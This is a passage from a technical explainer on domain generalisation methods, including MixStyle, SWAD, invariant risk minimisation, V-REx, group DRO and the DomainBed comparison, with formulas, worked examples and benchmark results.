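The method also worked in a reinforcement learning experiment where an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 time steps. Li and colleagues trained the agent with six pole lengths and tested it with three others, repeating this ten times with different splits. Agents trained with MLDG balanced the pole for 165 steps on average. Pooling the six training lengths gave an average of 97 steps, with enormous variation between runs, while training on a single random length gave 134, so pooling data from several domains is not always a safe default.

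### Altering images and mixing styles

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. A transformation $A$ gives, for each pair $(x,y)$, a new pair $(A(x),y)$ with the same label. Changing the brightness and contrast can imitate a different camera. Zhou and colleagues report in their survey that simple transformations work very well on medical images, where much of the shift comes from scanners that alter colour and geometry.

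The transformation must not make the label wrong. Flipping a photograph of a dog horizontally is harmless, but flipping a "b" turns it into a "d". Someone therefore has to choose transformations that suit the task, or set up a search for them.

Other methods compute how to alter the training images. Some change the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, but the changes are so small that critics doubt they resemble real shifts. Others train a second network to generate images unlike those in any training domain, which takes far more memory and time. Style transfer can also simulate a new domain, for example by redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting while keeping its content.

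One style-transfer technique, adaptive instance normalisation, relies on a property of convolutional networks. Such a network turns an image into a stack of channels, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Let $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ be the mean and standard deviation of a channel over all positions in image $x$. In the early layers, these two statistics capture much of an image's style, such as its colours and textures. Replacing those of image $x$ with those of image $\tilde x$ transfers the style:

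$$\sigma(\tilde x)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(\tilde x)$$

MixStyle uses this idea without drawing any new images. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, pair each training image $x$ with another image $\tilde x$ and mix their statistics:

$$\gamma = \lambda\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(\tilde x), \qquad \beta = \lambda\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\mu(\tilde x)$$

$$\mathrm{MixStyle}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

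The result passes through the rest of the network with the label of $x$. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in a photograph, and mean 6 and standard deviation 3 in a sketch. With $\lambda=0.75$, the mixed mean is 3 and the mixed standard deviation is 1.5. A position in the photograph with the value 3 is one standard deviation above the mean. It becomes 4.5, which is still one standard deviation above the new mean, so the pattern stays the same while its style moves towards that of the sketch.

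The network applies MixStyle in half of its training passes and not at test time. The usual setting draws $\lambda$ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most images keep nearly all of their own style or take on nearly all of the other image's style. Replacing the style outright was almost as accurate as mixing it in the tests (82.1% compared with 82.8%).

On PACS, with a newer and deeper network than the one in the MLDG tests, MixStyle raised average accuracy on unseen styles from 79.5% to 83.7% when it paired images from different domains. It reached 82.8% when it paired images at random, which needs no domain labels, and 80.4% when it paired images only within a domain. Accuracy on new images from the training domains stayed at about 99.5% with MixStyle. An ordinary validation set, which comes from those same domains, therefore reveals little about the 20-point drop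 on a new style without MixStyle.

MixStyle's effectiveness depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. On PACS, it worked best after the first three of the network's four blocks. Adding it after the fourth reduced accuracy to 75.6%, below that of ordinary training. The channel means in that block feed directly into the classifier and mostly carry information about the class, so mixing them confuses classes such as dog and guitar. A longer paper, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), extends the method to unlabelled images by first using the model to predict their labels.

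### Averaging the weights

An ensemble trains several models and combines their predictions. In domain generalisation, each model might specialise in one training domain, and a domain classifier can give more weight to the specialists whose domains resemble the new input. The drawback is that training and running several models takes more computation.

Weight averaging is cheaper. It takes the parameters of one network at several points in a single training run and averages them into one model, which costs no more to use than any other. It creates no artificial domains, but it addresses the same problem, and researchers can add it to most other methods. The standard version, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), has a simple formula, which *SelfReg* (2021) gives as

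$$\omega_{\mathrm{SWA}} = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\omega_{m+ic}$$

where $\omega_t$ is the full set of parameters after $t$ steps, $m$ is the first step included and $c$ is the interval between snapshots.

The usual explanation for why averaged weights tolerate shift is that they lie closer to the middle of a flat region of the loss. A new domain changes the loss slightly, which moves its minimum. If the loss is $100\theta^2$ and the minimum moves by 0.1, a model at the old minimum has a loss of 1. If the loss is $\theta^2$, the same move gives a loss of only 0.01. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region, and averaging points from around the edge gives one closer to the middle.

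Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, tried to make this argument precise. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a labelling rule that all domains share, they bound the risk in a new domain $T$ by

$$R_T(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta) \;+\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Div}(P_i,T) \;+\; \text{a term for limited data}$$

The first term is the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the parameters, which is low only in a flat region. The second measures how far the new domain is from the $N$ training domains. $\mathrm{Div}$ runs from 0 to 2 and equals 2 if two distributions do not overlap, as is nearly the case for photographs and sketches. The second term is then close to 1, the highest possible loss, so the bound gives almost no information about the shifts that matter most here, and the case for averaging depends on experiments.

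SWAD changes SWA in two ways. It averages the parameters from every step within a chosen period of training ($c=1$), whereas SWA usually averages fewer than ten snapshots. It also uses the validation loss to choose that period, which starts when the loss stops falling and ends when it has clearly risen again, in most tests by 30%. This excludes later parameters that overfit the training images, which is a real danger on small datasets such as PACS. The validation data come from the training domains, so the method uses nothing from the test domain.

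Cha and colleagues tested SWAD on five collections. Besides PACS, these were VLCS (photographs from four datasets), OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles), TerraIncognita (wild animals at different camera locations) and DomainNet (345 kinds of object in six styles). Average accuracies on unseen domains, in percent, include:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
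|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, rerun by Cha and colleagues | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| MLDG | 84.9 | 77.2 | 66.8 | 47.8 | 41.2 | 63.6 |
| CORAL (alignment) | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.7 | 41.5 | 64.5 |
| MixStyle, rerun by Cha and colleagues | 85.2 | 77.9 | 60.4 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 60.3 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |

SWAD beat Cha and colleagues' own rerun of ordinary training (ERM) by 2.7 points, which is a large gain for this field, and it improved results on all five collections. They put the gain at 3.6 points by comparing SWAD with an earlier published ERM average of 63.3%. But they trained on DomainNet for three times as long as the earlier work had, and the extra time also improved ordinary training. Adding SWAD to CORAL gave 67.3%.

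On PACS and VLCS together, standard SWA scored 81.2% and SWAD 83.0%. Averaging every step but fixing the start and end in advance gave 81.7%, while choosing the start and end well but averaging only every hundredth step gave 82.2%. The choice of start and end therefore seems to matter more than the number of steps averaged.

Cha and colleagues also measured how quickly the loss rises around each solution on PACS, and found that SWAD's solutions were the flattest. But sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for flat minima directly, raised the five-collection average to only 64.5% and did worse than ordinary training on TerraIncognita. This may be because its solutions were less flat than SWAD's, but SWAD's averaging could also help in some way unrelated to flatness.

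### Robust to which shifts?

Zhou and colleagues object in their survey that meta-learning has the same weakness as alignment, because the model becomes robust only to the kind of shift that training simulates. If the training domains are photographs, cartoons and paintings, MLDG can hold out any of the three, but every simulated shift is a change of style, so training does not prepare the model for objects seen from above. More training domains should help, and Wang and colleagues consider meta-learning well suited to problems with very many domains.

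The standard benchmarks largely hide this weakness. In PACS, the training domains differ from each other in style, and the test domain also differs from them in style. In a benchmark of rotated digits, the domains differ only in rotation. Zhou and colleagues called for tests of what they named heterogeneous shift, in which the new domain differs in a way that the training domains do not. For example, a model might be trained on photographs, paintings and sketches, then used on images taken from new viewpoints.

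They also report that augmentation did better than both alignment and meta-learning, and suggest combining the three. The evidence they cite is thin, consisting of one paper by Zhou's own group and an early version of the SWAD paper. The comparison in the MixStyle paper supports the claim on PACS, where the best augmentation methods scored 82.8% and 83.7%, the best meta-learning method 81.7% and the best alignment method 79.4%. But across Cha and colleagues' five collections, CORAL and MLDG beat MixStyle, which fell well below ordinary training on three of them.

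That is to be expected on TerraIncognita, where a new camera location changes the background and viewpoint as well as the colours. It is harder to explain on OfficeHome and DomainNet, whose domains differ mostly in style. Zhou and colleagues had reported a clear improvement on OfficeHome in the MixStyle paper, so the difference may come from the network or the settings. Whatever the cause, the gain on PACS does not necessarily extend to other shifts in style.

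In a February 2026 preprint, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues combine all three approaches in a method called RC-Align. Like MLDG, it takes a trial step on all but one of the training domains and scores the result on the remaining one. The trial step also includes class-conditional alignment, which pulls each example towards the average features of its class in the other domains. The third component, Manifold Mixup, blends the internal features of pairs of training examples.

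Their starting point is a bound on the risk in a held-out domain $i$, given the risk on the other training domains together, written $-i$:

$$R_i \;\le\; R_{-i} + \sum_c \lvert\pi_i(c)-\pi_{-i}(c)\rvert\,R_{-i,c} + L\sum_c \pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c})$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the share of examples in class $c$, $R_{-i,c}$ is the risk on that class, and $W_1$ is a distance between the features of the class in domain $i$ and in the other domains. $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The middle term covers changes in how common each class is, and the last covers changes in the features of each class. A change in class proportions therefore does little harm if the model is accurate on every class.

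To justify the alignment loss, Yeom and colleagues prove that the total distance between class features is at most the alignment loss plus two other quantities. One of these is the diameter of the feature space, and no two distributions in a space can be further apart than its diameter, so the inequality would hold even if alignment achieved nothing. Their measurements on VLCS provide better support, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the alignment loss and the gap between training and test error.

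RC-Align averaged 73.0% on the four collections other than DomainNet, compared with 72.0% for SWAD, 69.2% for MLDG and 68.9% for ordinary training. Five years of further work therefore improved on SWAD's average by about one point, and SWAD is still slightly ahead on PACS. MLDG led ordinary training by nearly three points on PACS in 2017, but that lead has almost disappeared with the deeper network now in standard use.

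Yeom and colleagues also measured the effect of each component on VLCS. Ordinary training scored 77.5% and MLDG 77.2%, although MLDG did better in the hardest domain (65.2% against 64.3%). Adding alignment to ordinary training raised its score to 79.6%. Adding the held-out-domain procedure then raised it to 80.2%, and Manifold Mixup to 81.0%. On this collection, at least, most of the improvement came from alignment, and simulating a new domain by holding one out added 0.6 percentage points.

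## From 2019: Invariant predictors and worst-group training

The methods described so far make the training domains look alike or simulate new ones. Two approaches from 2019 target spurious correlations more directly. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares the training domains to find features whose relation to the label is stable. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates training on the group of examples where the model currently does worst.

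### Keeping what stays the same

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) begins with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so grass is a spurious sign of a cow, as water was of a boat. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass, and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies by country but the link between cows and their shape does not, and pooling the two countries' photographs destroys this information.

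The idea comes from research on causation. If some inputs cause the label, the way they produce it should stay the same when other things change. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a cause $X_1$, a label $Y$ (here a number) and an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is simply $X_1$, in both domains. The best prediction from both inputs is

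$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2$$

This predictor relies mostly on $X_2$, a slightly noisy copy of the label. The weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other, which suggests that its relation to the label is not stable. In a domain where someone fixes $X_2$ at a million, any predictor that uses it will make very large errors, but predictions from $X_1$ alone will be as accurate as before.

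Aligning the features would not have found $X_1$, because its distribution differs between the domains. IRM lets the distribution of the features change and requires only that their relation to the label stay the same.

### The objective and its shortcut

IRM looks for features $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ such that $w$ is the best possible classifier for those features in every training domain $e$:

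$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

For the usual loss functions, the condition means that the average label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$, is the same in all domains where the value $h$ occurs. A useless feature, such as one that is always zero, also meets the condition if the domains have the same average label, so the first part of the objective, the total loss, is needed to rule it out.

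The problem has two levels, since each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. Solving it directly would mean finding the best classifier for every domain again each time the features change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction, and $w$ is a dummy classifier that multiplies this output by 1. The gradient measures how the loss in a domain would change if $w$ were slightly more or less than 1. If rescaling the outputs would reduce the loss, the predictor is not optimal for that domain, and the penalty is positive. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

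### Colored MNIST

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), then switch it with a probability that depends on the domain. This is 20% and 10% in the two training domains and 90% in the test domain.

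One can calculate the accuracy of two simple rules, a shape rule that predicts from the digit and a colour rule that predicts from the colour.

| Domain | Shape rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 75% | 80% |
| Second training domain | 75% | 90% |
| Test domain | 75% | 10% |

The colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in both training domains, so ordinary training favours it. It is also less stable, because a predictor that uses only colour should be 80% confident in the first domain and 90% in the second. If its confidence is 85% in both, it is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so the IRMv1 penalty is positive. A predictor that uses only shape should be 75% confident in every domain, and at that confidence its penalty is zero.

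Ordinary training (ERM) scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9% respectively. A network given greyscale images, which therefore could not use colour, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. These results show that IRM learned to mostly ignore colour, even though colour was not specified as the feature to ignore.

However, this comparison favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random hyperparameters for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three domains, including the test domain, but did no such search for ERM. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings and a squared loss, IRM still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the IRM network that performed best on the training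 domains did notably worse on the test domain than a predictor that always outputs zero, halfway between the two labels.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, blame the validation data. Validation images from the training domains have the same link between colour and label, so they favour models that use colour. Li, Wu and colleagues first train a network to predict an image's domain from its label and a learned representation. In Colored MNIST, only the colour can help with this, so the representation captures colour. They then pair each image, in both the training and validation data, with one that has a similar representation but the opposite label, so that colour no longer predicts the label in the paired data. Ordinary training on these pairs scored 69.7% on the reversed colours without using the test domain. It averaged 71.2%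 across the three possible test domains, up to 15 points better than earlier methods, which included adaptive risk minimisation.

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional alignment could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, since the digits and the label proportions are the same in every domain. Colored MNIST therefore also does not show that IRM is better than every kind of alignment. Class-conditional alignment would fail if the mix of digits changed.

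### A penalty of zero for a bad predictor

Kamath and colleagues found a flaw in the shortcut from IRM to IRMv1. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each equal to 1 or $-1$. The label $Y$ is also 1 or $-1$. They made the shape wrong 10% of the time in every domain, and the colour wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains. With a squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty for a domain is zero whenever

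$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X)\,(\Phi(X)-Y)\big]=0$$

This is a single average per domain, so errors on some inputs can cancel errors on others. True invariance requires the prediction to be right for each value of the features separately.

The table shows the result of training with each objective on unlimited data. The outputs are for a shape of 1; for a shape of $-1$, the signs and colours are reversed. In the test domain, the colour is wrong 90% of the time.

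| | ERM | IRM | IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output if the colour is 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Output if the colour is $-1$ | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss, first training domain | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss, second training domain | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss, test domain | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRM correctly ignores the colour. IRMv1 depends on it more than ERM does, yet its penalty is zero in all three domains. In the test domain, for example, the average label is 0 when shape and colour are both 1, and IRMv1 outputs 0.96. When the shape is 1 and the colour is $-1$, the average label is 0.98 and IRMv1 outputs 0.29. It is far too confident on 18% of the inputs and not nearly confident enough on the other 82%, and these errors cancel exactly in the penalty. Its training loss is lower than the invariant predictor's, so it scores better on the objective. Adding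 training domains does not help if the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

All three predictors agree on the label of every input, so the flaw harms confidence but not accuracy. With real networks and images, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in this setting. The original Colored MNIST benchmark, which made IRM well known, could not have revealed the flaw, because IRMv1 does select the shape rule at that benchmark's error rates.

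Small samples cause another problem. Suppose the shape is wrong 25% of the time in each of three training domains, and the colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time respectively. If random sampling moves these rates by half a percentage point or less, the only predictor that exactly satisfies the constraints may be the one that always outputs zero. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

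Even a perfectly invariant predictor may be the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which two features each have a stable relation to the label, but no predictor that uses both is invariant. IRM selects the second feature because it gives a slightly lower loss in the training domains, the only ones where IRM compares losses. In other domains that feature is almost always zero and therefore nearly useless.

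### How many domains IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski worked out how many training domains IRM needs to exclude unstable features. In their model, the label shifts some features by the same amount in every domain and shifts $d_e$ others, the environmental features, by amounts that vary between domains. If the inputs are a linear mixture of all these features and data are unlimited, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training domains. With $d_e$ or fewer, the predictor that minimises IRM's objective uses environmental features.

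A made-up example shows why. Suppose the background of each photograph has two measurements, greenness and brightness, with the same random variation in every country. In country A, the backgrounds of cows are on average 3 units greener and 1 unit brighter than a neutral background, and those of camels are 3 units less green and 1 unit less bright. In country B, the differences are 1 unit for greenness and 3 for brightness. Each measurement's average for a given animal changes between countries, but the sum of the two averages 4 for cows and $-4$ for camels in both. IRM's invariance requirement therefore does not rule out the sum, and its training objective favours using it because it helps to predict the label. If the differences for cows are $-1$ and $-3$ in a new country, and those for camels are the reverse, the sum predicts the wrong animal. Training data from a third country, with differences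 of 1 and 1, would have exposed the problem, because no combination of the two measurements works equally well in all three.

Real photographs probably have many such background features, but a benchmark like PACS offers only three training domains. Colored MNIST has one unstable feature and two training domains, which is just enough. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved their own sufficient condition, which is at least $d-r+d/r$ domains for inputs with $d$ dimensions and a representation of rank $r$. For 1,000 dimensions and a rank of 10, that is 1,090 domains. They called this condition pessimistic and noted that two domains had often been enough in their experiments.

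If the inputs are a non-linear function of the features, as in photographs, having enough training domains no longer ensures that IRM works. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the environmental features for inputs near the training domains and uses them everywhere else. Almost all training examples fall where the predictor ignores these features, with the share of exceptions shrinking exponentially as $d_e$ grows, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. In a domain far from those in training, the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM on nearly every input. If the correlation between the environmental features and the label is reversed strongly enough in that domain, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

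This result proves that a bad solution can score nearly perfectly on IRM's objective, which rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't prove that training will find such a solution. If the training domains cover the possibilities well enough to prevent one, ordinary training should also do well.

### Equal losses instead of equal classifiers

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, proposed a simpler test of stability, which is whether the model's loss is the same in every domain. Their method V-REx adds the variance of the losses as a penalty:

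$$\min_\theta\ \frac1k\sum_{e=1}^{k}R^e(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big[R^e(\theta)\big]$$

In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 in the training domains, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule's error rates have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of zero. With the error rate as the loss, the shape rule has a lower V-REx objective than the colour rule when $\lambda$ is greater than 40.

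The name comes from a related objective, which *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains. It minimises the worst weighted combination of the domains' losses, where the weights add up to 1 but some can be negative. Weights of 2 and $-1$ turn the colour rule's errors into $2\times0.2-0.1=0.3$, which extends the trend between the two domains to a more extreme one. The shape rule's error stays at 0.25, which is lower. If the weights cannot be negative, the colour rule's worst-case error is only 0.2, so a model trained only to do well on the worse of these two domains would learn to use colour.

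The equal-loss test fails when some domains are harder than others. If one hospital's scans are blurrier, even a model that uses the right features will make more errors there, and V-REx penalises it for that. IRM can tolerate such differences. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, in the model they analysed, V-REx and similar alternatives have the same weaknesses as IRM.

### Training on the worst group

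Group DRO needs someone to say which correlation is spurious. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data by label and by the suspect feature. For Colored MNIST this would give four groups, such as red images with the label 0. The colour rule is wrong about every image in that group, whereas the shape rule is right about 75% of each group. Training minimises the loss in the worst group:

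$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Minimising the worst-group loss also minimises the worst loss over all mixtures of the groups, since no mixture can have a higher loss than its worst group. The method therefore directly addresses subpopulation shift, but it does not guarantee good performance on groups absent from the training data.

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws an example from some group $g$, raises that group's weight in line with the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model:

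$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))},\qquad q\leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$$

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With $\eta_q=1$, one step on each moves the weights to about 0.31 and 0.69, so the harder group has more than twice as much influence on the model as the other. In practice the step size is much smaller. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

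Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. They also tested the method on photographs of celebrities (CelebA), where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men. A third test used pairs of sentences (MultiNLI), where the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

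At first, group DRO gave little or no improvement over ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% for both methods, and on MultiNLI it was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

Large networks can fit their training data perfectly. When the loss is close to zero on every training image, it is also close to zero in every group, so worst-group training has little left to improve. A network can reach this point by memorising the 56 training images of waterbirds on land while still relying on the background for all the others. It then fails on new images of waterbirds on land.

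Strong regularisation prevents this. Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty on large parameters from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds, so that the network could no longer fit every image. It now had to trade some errors against others, and the choice of objective mattered. Another approach was to stop training after a single pass through the data. The results on Waterbirds, in percent, were:

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
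|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong parameter penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Regularisation made ERM much less accurate on the smallest groups, because errors on them add little to the average loss. Group DRO avoids this by minimising the loss of the worst-performing group. On CelebA, the strong penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ERM. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but early stopping did, with worst-group accuracies of 77.7% for group DRO and 66.0% for ERM.

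Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images, and a tenth of that to a group 100 times larger. The adjustment makes the algorithm put more weight on small groups. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

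A simpler method is to sample all the groups equally often. With settings tuned for each method, this reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. It also came fairly close to group DRO on CelebA. Much of the benefit on these two datasets therefore comes from knowing the groups and giving the small ones more weight. But on MultiNLI, equal sampling scored 64.8%, lower than ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%.

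The Waterbirds result also depended on a validation set with many more birds on unusual backgrounds than the training set had. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

### When the domain labels are missing

IRM and V-REx need a domain label for each training example, and group DRO needs a group label. Often nobody has recorded these labels, but approximate ones may be enough for group DRO. In a further test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Trained with the resulting 64 groups, group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four true groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with exact labels and 37.8% for ERM.

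Other methods infer the domains from the data. The best known is EIIL, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager and colleagues, 2020). It starts from a trained classifier and gives every training example a probability of belonging to one of two domains. It adjusts these probabilities so that the classifier violates invariance as much as possible, then applies an invariance method such as IRM to the inferred domains. An ordinary classifier trained on Colored MNIST relies on colour, so the split that most violates invariance puts the images whose colour matches the label in one domain and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in one domain and always wrong in the other, whereas in the original domains it is right 80% and 90% of the time.

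*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports that domains inferred in this way can work better than the original ones on Colored MNIST, and that they allow invariant learning even with data from a single domain. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) recommends the approach for fairness problems where people's demographic groups are unrecorded.

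But EIIL works here because the first classifier relied on the spurious feature. If it had relied on shape, EIIL would have separated the images whose shape matches the label from those whose shape does not. Shape would then have looked unstable, and IRM would have discarded it. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) tries to reduce this dependence by alternating between training the model that infers domains and training the invariant model, so that each can correct the other.

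*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves that, for data in the form of graphs, such as molecules, no method can identify the stable features without domain labels unless it makes some further assumption. The argument also works for shapes and colours. Suppose the shape predicts the wrong label 20% of the time in both of two equally large domains, while the colour does so 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other. If the roles are swapped, so that the colour is stable and the shape varies, the pooled data are exactly the same. A method without domain labels must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. In the paper's experiments, two methods that infer domains for graphs failed to recover them and did worse than ordinary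 training.

A more recent method learns which domains to create. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (UAED), start with a family of transformations of the training data, such as rotations by different angles or different strengths of the link between colour and label. UAED learns a probability distribution $\Pi$ over these transformations, alternating between updates to $\Pi$ and updates to the model. It minimises the sum of the average loss on the transformed data, the penalty of a method such as IRM or V-REx, and a term that keeps $\Pi$ close to a starting distribution $\Pi_0$. Matymov and colleagues report that UAED improves worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks and keeps average accuracy competitive.

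They also prove a guarantee for new mixtures of transformations. For losses between 0 and 1, if the test domains follow a distribution $G$ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\Pi$ is at most $\rho$, the expected loss rises by at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$, plus a term for limited data. A divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of 0.1, but a divergence of 2 allows a rise of 1, which is the largest possible for such losses, so the bound is no longer informative. The guarantee also covers only shifts that the chosen transformations can produce. UAED needs no domain labels, but someone still has to suspect that colour or background matters to include it among the transformations.

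## From 2020: Controlled comparisons with ordinary training

Most of the methods above beat ordinary training (ERM) in the papers that introduced them. But those papers used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings, so it is hard to tell how much of each gain came from the method itself. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen methods, including ERM, under identical conditions and found almost none of the earlier gains.

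### The same search for every method

Their software, DomainBed, covers seven datasets. Two contain handwritten digits (Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST), and the other five are PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. DomainBed hides each domain in turn and trains on the rest. For each method and hidden domain, it tries 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training a total of 58,000 models.

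Someone then has to pick one of the 20 models. This step, called model selection, is easy in ordinary machine learning, where a validation set comes from the same distribution as the test set. In domain generalisation no such set is available, and many earlier papers did not explain how they had made the choice. DomainBed compares three rules:

- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of the images from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
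- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra models, each without one of the training domains, and scores each model on the domain it missed. The settings with the best average win, and a final model trains on all the training domains. This assumes that the domains are draws from a common distribution, as Blanchard and colleagues did in 2011.
- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. Nobody has these in practice, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

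These are the average accuracies over the seven datasets, in percent:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet (randomises image style) | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup (blends images from two domains) | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Marginal transfer | 66.2 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
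| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| Adaptive risk minimisation | 66.1 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
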